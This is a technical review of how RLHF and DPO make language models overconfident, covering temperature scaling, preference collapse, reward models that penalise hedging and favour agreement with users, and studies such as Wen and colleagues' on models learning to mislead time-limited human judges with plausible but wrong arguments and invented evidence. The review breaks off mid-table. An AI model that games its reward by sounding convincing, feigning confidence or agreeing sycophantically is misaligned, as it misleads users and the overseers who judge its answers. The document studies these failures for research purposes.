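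Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, where the starting model is the prior belief and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of new evidence. This helps explain the overconfidence. The rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 only reflect how often each answer is right, which the model's probabilities already expressed, but training updates them as if the model had seen new evidence that was 403 times more likely if A were right than if B were.

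*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the starting model could produce. The paper concludes that the penalty avoids mode collapse, the concentration of outputs on one or a few answers. But a guarantee of some probability is weak in practice, because the 0.06% left for B satisfies it.

### Many right answers

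Some tasks have many acceptable answers, such as different programs that all pass a test. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines the case where every right answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a model earns the same reward by always giving one right answer as by varying among all of them. With a very small penalty, the optimum is the starting model with its wrong answers removed, so the right answers keep their relative proportions.

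That would preserve much of the model's variety, but a real network usually cannot reproduce this optimum exactly. Dymetman compares imperfect alternatives in an example with five possible outputs, three of them right. One is right 93% of the time and stays close to the ideal proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. His figures imply that the second scores better once $\beta$ falls below about 0.064, because the gain in accuracy then outweighs the penalty for lost variety. This may help explain why Oh and colleagues' Sokoban model solved more puzzles on the first attempt but fewer over 128 attempts.

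### When one temperature can undo the sharpening

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a number $T$ before converting them into probabilities. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With two answers, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by $T$. In the example with $\beta=0.1$, training raised the log-odds from 1.39 to 7.39, so a temperature of about 5.3 restores the original probability of 80%.

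The same temperature also works fairly well for other beliefs, provided the average reward for each answer still equals its chance of being right:

| Belief before training | Probability after training | After applying $T=5.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 61% |
| 80% | 99.94% | 80% |
| 95% | 99.999% | 90% |

The three probabilities stay in the same order, so we can still tell from the sharpened values which answers are more doubtful. No single temperature restores them all exactly, because 60% needs a temperature of 5.9 and 95% needs 4.1. One temperature would work exactly for every question if the reward were the logarithm of the model's belief. Training would then raise each original probability to the power $1+1/\beta$, and a temperature of $1+1/\beta$ would reverse that.

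All this assumes that the reward tracks the model's own belief. Suppose instead that the reward model also adds a bonus for attractive style. A bonus that both answers receive cancels out, because only the difference between the rewards matters. If only one answer gets it, the same 80% belief can lead to very different results:

| Style bonus | Probability of A after training | After applying $T=5.3$ |
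|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94% | 80% |
| 0.5 for A | 99.9996% | 91% |
| 0.5 for B | 92% | 61% |
| 0.8 for B | 35% | 47% |

No single temperature can restore 80% in every row. In the last row, training has made B the preferred answer, and temperature can't reverse that because it doesn't change the order of the options. To correct the probabilities, we would need to know how much of the reward came from style.

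### Temperature repair in real models

Kadavath and colleagues tested temperature scaling on a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three evaluations. Since the same temperature worked on all three, much of the miscalibration seems to have come from RLHF sharpening the probabilities fairly uniformly. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

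A single temperature improved calibration much less in the chat models that Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*. They chose the temperature using general instructions and answers written by GPT-4, then tested it on other questions. Their own method adds a layer that sets a separate temperature for each token. The table gives the ECE.

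| Model and test | No correction | One temperature | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen 7B, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| Qwen 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

Most tokens in an ordinary answer don't carry factual content, so a temperature that suits the whole text may not suit the few tokens where factual confidence matters. This could explain why one temperature helped so little. But the adaptive method also used a different training loss. Whenever the model's top choice differed from the next token in GPT-4's answer, this loss pushed the model towards giving every token the same probability.

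Most of the gain on MMLU came from this change. With ordinary log loss, the adaptive method reduced Llama 2 7B's ECE only to 0.226, compared with 0.125 under the new loss. A lower ECE did not always make the confidence more useful. For Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, the adaptive method cut the ECE from 0.150 to 0.061 but left the Brier score at 0.200. The Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so that separation had probably become worse. A single temperature gave a similar ECE of 0.065 and a better Brier score of 0.185.

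### Using the base model as a reference

Choosing a temperature normally requires questions with known answers. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead give the base and chat models the same unlabelled questions and choose the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

The method uses only questions on which both models choose the same answer. Suppose a question has two options, and the base model gives A 30% while the chat model prefers A. Raising the temperature moves the chat model's probability for A closer to 30%, but it stays above 50% at any finite temperature and would reach 50% only at an infinite one. Including such questions would therefore push the temperature too high and make the chat model underconfident. The 30% is also the base model's probability for an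 answer it did not choose, so it may be a poor estimate of how often the chat model is right when it chooses A.

Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, this method cut the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086, and of Llama 3 70B from 0.129 to 0.078. Both results were slightly better than temperature scaling's with labelled questions, though each subject had few such questions. The base model does not have to belong to the same family. With Gemma 3 12B's base model as the reference, the method cut the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

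Luo and colleagues also tested three Llama 3.1 8B models from the Allen Institute for AI on the medical questions:

| Training | ECE before correction | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO made calibration much worse, but after temperature scaling the three Brier scores were almost identical. On this test, a single temperature could therefore remove nearly all the extra harm from DPO.

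These corrections help people interpret a model's confidence, but generating text at a high temperature can ruin the text. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member. At a temperature of 1.4, one story broke down into fragments of code and non-words. A developer can avoid this by generating the answer at a normal temperature and adjusting only the confidence reported with it.

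### Preference collapse

The argument so far has assumed rewards for right answers, but RLHF uses rewards learned from human choices. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe "preference collapse", in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences. They show that this can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

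One cause is a starting model that already strongly favours one answer. With $\beta=1$, the odds after RLHF are the starting model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. If 80% of raters prefer A to B but the starting model chooses A only 1% of the time, the trained model chooses A about 4% of the time. When Xiao, Li and colleagues generated pairs of answers with Llama 2 7B, the starting model often gave one answer in a pair almost all the probability. They suggest this may be because the answers differ in length, since longer answers usually have lower probabilities.

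A small $\beta$ can also cause collapse by exaggerating the raters' preferences. Slocum and colleagues show that, for two answers, the optimum is

$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$. If the starting model has no preference and 80% of raters choose A, then at $\beta=0.1$ the trained model chooses A 99.9999% of the time.

Researchers disagree about whether the reward or the drift penalty causes the concentration. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the goal of maximising average reward and argues that the penalty only resists the collapse. The formula supports the second view in one respect, because without a reward the penalty would keep the starting probabilities. Slocum and colleagues are concerned that $\beta$ controls both how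 closely the model follows its starting point and how varied its answers are. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to allow more change therefore also gets more concentrated answers.

Their solution is to control variety and closeness to the starting model with separate settings. They tested it on a Mistral 7B model that had already been through SFT. Ordinary DPO worsened the model's calibration on MMLU and TruthfulQA, but DPO with more weight on variety made it better calibrated than it had been before preference training. Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary DPO. This is encouraging, but the theory behind it concerns matching raters' preferences, and an answer that 80% of raters prefer does not necessarily have an 80% chance of being true.

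Too much variety can also make text incoherent. Xiao, Li and colleagues replaced the drift penalty with a bonus for variety, which in theory makes the model match the reward model's preferences exactly. When they trained OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, this way, its text became largely meaningless. There are far more meaningless strings than meaningful ones, and a reward model trained on real answers may not score them low enough. They fixed this by applying the bonus only to answers to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability.

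### Why DPO can widen a preference without limit

DPO can sharpen preferences further because it trains on individual choices. If many people judge the same pair and 80% prefer A, the DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta)=0.8$, where $\Delta$ is again the margin that training has added in A's favour. At $\beta=0.1$, this makes $\Delta$ about 13.9, which is very large. In many datasets, however, each pair has only one recorded choice. The observed preference is then 100%, and the loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, without ever reaching a minimum.

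Training a network on one pair also changes its margins on similar pairs, so conflicting choices among those pairs can limit how far the margins grow. This limit weakens as the network memorises more individual pairs. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that one pass of DPO over the data did little harm to an existing chat model, while eight or ten passes did much more.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model's tendency to strongly favour one answer in a pair carries over to multiple-choice questions, so that it strongly favours one letter whether or not that letter is correct. This explanation is plausible, but the paper's experiments mainly test a remedy.

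The remedy, "calibration-aware fine-tuning", is a further round of SFT on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. The researchers applied it to four chat models, three of them trained with DPO. They then measured the ECE on new questions from the same three benchmarks and on ARC-Challenge, a science test that was not part of the training:

| Model | Same benchmarks: before | One temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: before | One temperature | Fine-tuning |
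|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning was better on the familiar benchmarks, but on ARC-Challenge each method had the lower ECE for two models. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy slightly and did not consistently harm chat quality. In comparisons of answers from before and after fine-tuning, GPT-4 chose the fine-tuned version in 46% to 62% of cases, depending on the model.

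A more intensive version raised Tülu 3's accuracy on the familiar benchmarks from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090 rather than 0.024. Xiao, Hou and colleagues explain this with a theory that perfect calibration is impossible above a certain accuracy. This claim seems too strong for ordinary ECE, because a model can always reach zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. The result is better evidence of a trade-off in this training method than of a general limit.

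### Does RLHF cause more mode collapse than other training?

The main dissent is *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a 2023 post by the AI safety company Conjecture. It responded to an earlier post about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that repeatedly answered 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. Many readers blamed RLHF, but OpenAI later revealed that it had trained this model with supervised fine-tuning on highly rated outputs.

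Conjecture compared text-davinci-002 with its base model and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97. The base model's next-token predictions were not consistently more varied than the other two models' across four prompts asking for random numbers. Conjecture also argued that the drift penalty should keep an RLHF model's entropy close to its base model's, and knew of no strong reason for RLHF to cause more collapse than other fine-tuning.

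The experiment was small, and commenters objected to its measure because a model can have many choices for its next word and still end every story the same way. One commenter found that text-davinci-003 kept returning to the same sentimental style of poetry, while text-davinci-002 changed topics and forms easily. Conjecture acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published after the experiment, gave an example of RLHF lowering entropy.

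The argument about the penalty is also weaker than it looks. In the example with $\beta=0.1$, entropy falls by 99%, from 0.50 to 0.005, with a KL divergence of only 0.22. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) derives a similar limit for calibration, showing that ECE can rise by at most $2\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$, averaged over prompts. But ECE cannot exceed 1, so the limit is uninformative once the divergence reaches 0.125. In the paper's experiments, ECE rose as preference training continued.

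A stronger reason to expect SFT and reinforcement learning to differ is that SFT fits the frequencies in its examples, whereas the reward sharpens the distribution that reinforcement learning aims for. Lambert describes another difference, which matters when a network cannot match its target exactly. SFT heavily penalises a model for missing any kind of answer in the data, so the model tends to cover them all. Reinforcement learning mainly penalises answers that are unlikely under the target, so a model can do well by concentrating on one good kind. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that this kind of collapse remains common in practice.

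The comparisons between training stages are also evidence against Conjecture's conclusion, since calibration was worse after DPO than after SFT in several of them, though few of them involved PPO.

Conjecture was right that SFT can cause collapse too, but its main example involved SFT on outputs selected for their high ratings. Suppose a model answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and raters approve 80% of the A answers and 20% of the B answers. Then 94% of the approved answers are A, so SFT on them would teach the model to answer A 94% of the time. A second round of selection and training would raise this to 98.5%. Selecting examples by their ratings can therefore sharpen a model's probabilities without any reinforcement learning.

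## Do raters and reward models prefer confident answers?

Sharpening makes a model overconfident even when the reward is fair. A reward that favours confidence, like the style bonus in the earlier example, would make it more overconfident. Several teams have looked for this preference in people, preference datasets and reward models.

### Identical answers with different confidence scores

Leng and colleagues first asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering, both before and after preference training (PPO for Llama 3 8B, DPO for Tülu 2 7B). On common-sense questions, the SFT models used a fairly wide range of scores, while the PPO and DPO models mostly gave scores near the top. The same shift appeared on five other datasets.

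The researchers then tested whether reward models encourage this. They used RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They gave the reward models an instruction that answers should end with a confidence score, then made two copies of each answer, one ending with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. A good reward model should give the better answers a higher reward when they carry high confidence, and the worse answers a higher reward when they carry low confidence. The reward models gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward in both cases. When the better answer carried the low score and the worse answer the high one, they ranked the worse answer first much more often than they had without any scores.

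This bias was stronger in some reward models than in others, and weaker without the instruction that explained the scores. Preference datasets seldom contain confidence scores, so the reward models probably did not learn the bias from raters' reactions to them. The models may have treated a "2" at the end of an answer as a low grade for the answer, though Leng and colleagues did not test this. They also compared high scores only with low ones, so their results do not show whether the models rewarded high confidence or penalized low confidence.

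### How the bias reaches the model

The paper's main experiments compare several ways of training Llama 3 8B from the same SFT model. The table averages results over six datasets, with the models answering without reasoning first. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard measure the quality of open-ended answers, and higher scores are better. PPO-M and PPO-C are the paper's two remedies.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
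|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 | 7.81 | 13.4 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.542 | 7.87 | 13.7 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsens calibration compared with SFT, but ECE fell in nine of their twelve Llama comparisons (six with reasoning and six without) because accuracy rose. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, PPO raised Llama's average confidence in all twelve comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points. The SFT model's average stated confidence was already 86% to 99%, depending on the test, so most of the overconfidence was there before PPO.

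The reward model's bias could have little effect in ordinary PPO, because the training prompts did not include a request to state confidence. For the third row, the researchers added that request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. The resulting model's average stated confidence was about 99% or more on every dataset, and its AUROC fell almost to chance. PPO-M used the same prompts with a corrected reward model, and both measures were better. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the reward model's bias causes overconfidence, because the two runs differ only in the reward model.

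### Two repairs

PPO-M corrects the reward model before PPO starts. The researchers took an existing reward model and trained it further on pairs of answers from public preference datasets, with a high score $h$ or a low score $l$ attached to each answer. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,h)-r(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(y_r,l)-r(y_r,h)\big)$$

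The first term trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the chosen answer, and the second trains it to prefer low confidence on the rejected one. But a rejected answer is not always wrong. In some mathematics pairs, both answers reach the same result by different methods. So where the datasets included quality scores, the researchers kept only pairs with a large difference in quality.

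PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses its scores. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for the remaining text, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards. The final reward is

$$r=\hat r+w(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $w$ is 2 in the main experiments. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 1.5 earns 2 if the model states full confidence and 1 if it states none. An answer that scores 0.5 earns 0 with full confidence and 1 with none.

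The formula is linear in $s$, so the reward is always highest at a stated confidence of 0 or 10. It also rewards high confidence in any answer that the reward model scores highly, including a well-written falsehood. PPO-C therefore trains the model to state lower confidence in poor answers, but not to report an accurate probability.

The results fit this. Both methods lowered ECE, PPO-C more than PPO-M, but neither changed AUROC much, so the models' confidence was less inflated but not much better at identifying errors. Conversational quality fell a little with PPO-M and slightly more with PPO-C. With $w$ at 0.5, PPO-C scored 14.7 on Arena-Hard but had an average ECE of 0.410, almost the same as ordinary PPO's. Raising $w$ to 2 lowered the ECE to 0.334 and the Arena-Hard score to 13.7. Using both methods together was no better than using one.

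A version for DPO worked better. The researchers added the two PPO-M terms to the DPO loss and used it to further train a Mistral 7B chat model. Averaged over the same six datasets, ECE fell from 0.395 to 0.264, and AUROC rose from 0.553 to 0.609. Ordinary DPO on the same data reduced ECE only to 0.325 and lowered AUROC to 0.541. The modified version also raised the Arena-Hard score from 13.4 to 15.9, so in this case better discrimination did not require worse answers.

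### Plain, emphatic and hedged statements

People seldom ask a chat model to rate its confidence out of 10. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied ordinary phrases such as "I'm certain it's" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's", using 284 exam questions and nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When given only the question, the models expressed certainty or doubt in only 5% of answers. When the prompt asked for such expressions, most of the models used emphatic phrases more often than hedges. Only 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones, so the phrases carried some information about accuracy.

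The researchers then showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, with only the opening words of a model's reply. Participants had to decide whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on the reply about 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic or plain, such as "The answer is", and looked up the answer about 90% of the time when it was hedged. Readers therefore treat a reply that doesn't mention confidence much like one that expresses certainty.

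In a longer version of the game, other participants answered 50 questions and learned after each one whether the model had been right. When emphatic phrases always went with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, people made the correct choice 97% of the time. A second group saw five emphatic wrong answers among the first 20 questions. Their later choices were only 86% correct, even though the model's phrases were fully reliable by then. A third group instead saw five hedged right answers, and their later choices were 98% correct. Early overconfidence therefore harmed later choices more than early underconfidence did, though each group had only 25 people.

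Zhou and colleagues also scored these phrases with a public reward model from OpenAssistant, a project that builds open chat models. Plain statements received an average of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The reward model therefore penalised emphatic certainty as well as doubt, though it penalised doubt more heavily. Training a language model with such a reward would push it towards plain statements, which readers still take as confident.

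The researchers also found that, when prompted to express certainty or doubt, the base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 hedged more often than they used emphasis, as did a GPT-3 model trained with SFT alone. The versions trained with RLHF generally used emphasis more often than hedges. A reward model that prefers plain statements to emphasis would not by itself explain this shift. It could explain the loss of hedges, which would leave a model with few options besides emphasis when the prompt demands some expression of certainty.

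The OpenAssistant reward model is old and fairly weak, but newer ones also penalize hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside four recent reward models, one of which led a public ranking. They began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average.

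The researchers could remove much of this bias without retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, $h$, from which it calculates the reward. They averaged the difference in $h$ between hedged and plain versions of the same answers. This gave a direction $p$, scaled to length 1, and they subtracted each new answer's component along it:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

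Accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. After the change, the reward models scored plain answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they could not. They therefore already had some information about when doubt was appropriate, but the general penalty for hedging had outweighed it.

The method was less reliable for answers labelled with "low", "medium" or "high" confidence. For one reward model, it raised the correlation between the model's preferred label and whether the model had picked the right answer from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, although subtracting only half of the component did not lower it. That model's preference for "high" evidently reflected some information about the answer.

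### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy can create false confidence too. Suppose a user writes that Bill Clinton was president in 2006 and asks for confirmation. If the model agrees, the user appears to have independent confirmation, but the model has only repeated the user's claim.

Fein and colleagues checked whether reward models favour such agreement. They kept only questions on which a reward model gave the right answer its highest score, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models sided with it in 24% to 63% of cases:

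| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The Allen Institute's reward model almost always scores agreement above disagreement when the user is right, but it also does so in most cases when the user is wrong. This makes the bias hard to remove. Subtracting a single direction did not work, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other losses. These tests measure the incentive for sycophancy, not how sycophantic a trained chat model is.

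### Convincing judges who have little time

A model can also seem reliable by arguing well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model of similar size wrote solutions to algorithm problems. The researchers trained both models with SFT and then PPO.

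The reading experiments used two reward models. One was trained on users' general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat models. The other was trained on people's judgements of arguments about passages like those in the experiments. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two easiest tests, to imitate the simple tests that people had written in a pilot study.

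The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. PPO barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the verdicts considerably. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO.

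| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Part of the effect came directly from greater coherence. Before PPO, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer at first and the other by the end. After PPO, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more plausible. In programming, wrong solutions became harder to read and could pass every test a judge wrote. Training removed the contradictions and obvious bugs that had helped judges notice mistakes, but the mistakes remained. The judges put in at least as much effort after PPO, using the full three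 minutes for reading in both cases and spending slightly longer on the programs.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the reading experiments. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them off after fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. When the critics repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

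Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with general preferences, using a newer Llama model, step-by-step reasoning, and full passages for both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO. When they shortened the model's passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not count this as reward hacking, because accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. But Wen and colleagues were worried about approval rising even when accuracy stays flat.

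The original researchers replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that the missing passages were realistic because people with little time cannot check a long article either. That fairly describes some rating work, but the original paper had not mentioned the restriction. The critics did not repeat the study with human judges, and they doubted that similar but milder problems explained most of the programming result. The reading experiments are therefore best treated as evidence of what RLHF does when the reward model cannot detect the truth, and as much weaker evidence of what it does when the reward model can.

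### Explanations that do not expose mistakes

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing*, tested whether a model's explanations help readers to judge its answers, and whether this changes during training. A simple count of correct verdicts would be misleading, because a reader who accepts everything from a model that is right 90% of the time is also right 90% of the time. The researchers therefore sorted answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the explanation. They then averaged the share of correct verdicts with the explanation:

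$$v=\tfrac14\,(v_{\text{right, judged correctly}}+v_{\text{right, misjudged}}+v_{\text{wrong, judged correctly}}+v_{\text{wrong, misjudged}})$$

A rater that accepts every answer scores 0.5, and a perfect rater scores 1. Most of the raters were language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Two open models, Tülu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, became far more accurate from the base model to the final version, by up to 56 percentage points on school mathematics. The score $v$ changed little. On school mathematics it peaked after SFT and fell after DPO, and the fall came from wrong answers. When raters had accepted one of Tülu's wrong answers without an explanation, seeing the explanation led them to reject it 71.7% of the time after SFT, but only 60.2% after DPO. Zhu and colleagues suggest that DPO made the explanations of wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing. Alternatively, the later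 model may have failed on harder questions, where mistakes are harder to spot. Sorting the answers by the rater's first verdict only partly controls for this.

In a small study of 19 students, explanations did not help people either. The students judged competition problems correctly 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% with an explanation.

Adding new information to explanations improved $v$ more than simplifying their language, which gave no consistent gain. On mathematics, rewriting an explanation using the model's other attempts at the same problem raised $v$ by 0.02 to 0.08. On factual questions, marking the claims that a stronger model had flagged as doubtful raised $v$ by 0.03 to 0.09.

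### People, data or reward model?

The evidence that human raters prefer confident answers is weaker than the evidence that reward models do. Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets used to train the OpenAssistant reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones, and raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones. Raters also slightly preferred plain answers to emphatic ones. The compared answers differed in content, so raters may have rejected some hedged answers because they were worse.

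The reward model's preference looks much stronger. Its average scores for plain and hedged statements differ by 5.89, which under the usual formula for reward models predicts that people would choose the plain statement more than 99% of the time. The comparison is rough because the model scored unfinished openings such as "I think it's", which were probably rare in its training data. But it suggests that a reward model can turn a mild preference in its data into a nearly absolute one. Developers can therefore reduce the bias by correcting the reward model, as Leng et al. and Fein et al. did, without changing what people prefer.

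Labellers' preferences also depend on the instructions developers give them. Labellers who are told to reward humility may teach a model to hedge more without making its hedges more informative, as InstructGPT's answer about the pumpkin suggested.

Raters who know the right answer remove part of the problem. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled the judges far less often. Informed raters could also give a model a reason to hedge. Suppose they give a plain right answer 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, a hedged wrong answer 0.2 and a plain wrong answer 0. A model with a chance $q$ of being right expects $q$ points from a plain answer and $0.2+0.6q$ from a hedged one, so hedging has the higher expected score whenever $q$ is below 50%. Under the ranking that Fein and colleagues found, a plain answer scores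 higher than a hedged one whether it is right or wrong, so hedging lowers the expected score however unsure the model is.

Even the informed raters' scores only train a model to distinguish confidence above 50% from confidence below it. A model would answer plainly whether it was 51% or 99% sure, and rewarding it for expressing the difference requires a proper scoring rule.

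## Is the self-knowledge lost, or only missing from what the model says?

A model that gives every answer in the same confident tone may still contain information about which answers are doubtful. If it does, people could recover that information by rescaling the model's probabilities, asking a different question or reading the numbers inside the network. If training has erased the information, only further training could restore it.

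### The argument over GPT-4's plots

OpenAI's plots of GPT-4 before and after post-training set off an online debate in 2023. One commenter guessed that RLHF was unwittingly training the model to lie. Paul Christiano, lead author of an early paper on reinforcement learning from human preferences, disagreed. He wrote that if a model assigns A an 80% chance of being right and B a 20% chance, he would probably want it to answer A every time, or better still "probably A". He would not generally want it to answer B one time in five.

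His point was that a chat model's token probabilities describe what it will say. A base model predicts text, so with a suitable prompt its probability for "yes" is also an estimate of the chance that "yes" is right. A chat model learns to give the best reply, so it puts nearly all its probability on "yes" when "yes" is the likelier answer. Similarly, a person who is 80% sure that a train leaves at nine will say "nine" every time they are asked. On a calibration plot, those answers would appear as 100% confidence, although the person is still only 80% sure.

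Another commenter found it curious that RLHF does not act as a proper scoring rule on factual questions. If it did, the probability of saying "yes" would equal the probability that "yes" is right. The commenter argued that an ideal objective would reward only factual accuracy on a yes-or-no question, so a gap between the two probabilities suggests a fault in the objective or in how researchers obtained the probability. But rewarding accuracy is not enough to make the two probabilities equal, because a model rewarded only for right answers does best by always giving the likelier one.

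Christiano accepted that RLHF is probably not a proper scoring rule, even when someone asks the model for a number, because a learned reward model does not make good quantitative trade-offs. He considered this separate from the problem in the plots.

The commenter granted that the gap might be harmless if people could get calibrated confidence just by asking, but still thought calibrated token probabilities would be worth having. Two practical reasons to agree are that a program can read these probabilities without asking a second question, for example to decide when to look something up, and that nobody has to find a good wording for the request.

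The post-trained GPT-4 was much better calibrated on options it gave 10% to 40% than on options it gave 60% to 90%. A further objection was that Christiano's account does not explain this difference, but sharpening can produce it on a four-option exam. Suppose a calibrated model gives the options 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, and training squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. They become 69%, 25%, 3% and 3%. The option now at 69% is still right 50% of the time, a gap of 19 points, while the option now at 25% is still right 30% of the time, a gap of 5 points.

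If Christiano is right, the model's belief should still be available somewhere other than in the probability of its answer. But he predicted that the confidence a model states in words would be much less accurate than a base model's token probabilities, and that base and RLHF models would probably be about equally good at stating their confidence.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Tian and colleagues compared the probability a chat model assigns to its answer with the probability it states when asked. The researchers could not see token probabilities for many of these models, so they estimated the assigned probability by asking each question ten times and taking the share of the most common answer.

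The table includes their measure of ranking, the area under the selective accuracy curve, which is the model's accuracy on its most confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off. Unlike AUROC, it also rises when the model gets more answers right.

| Model and questions | ECE, ten samples | ECE, stated | Ranking, ten samples | Ranking, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
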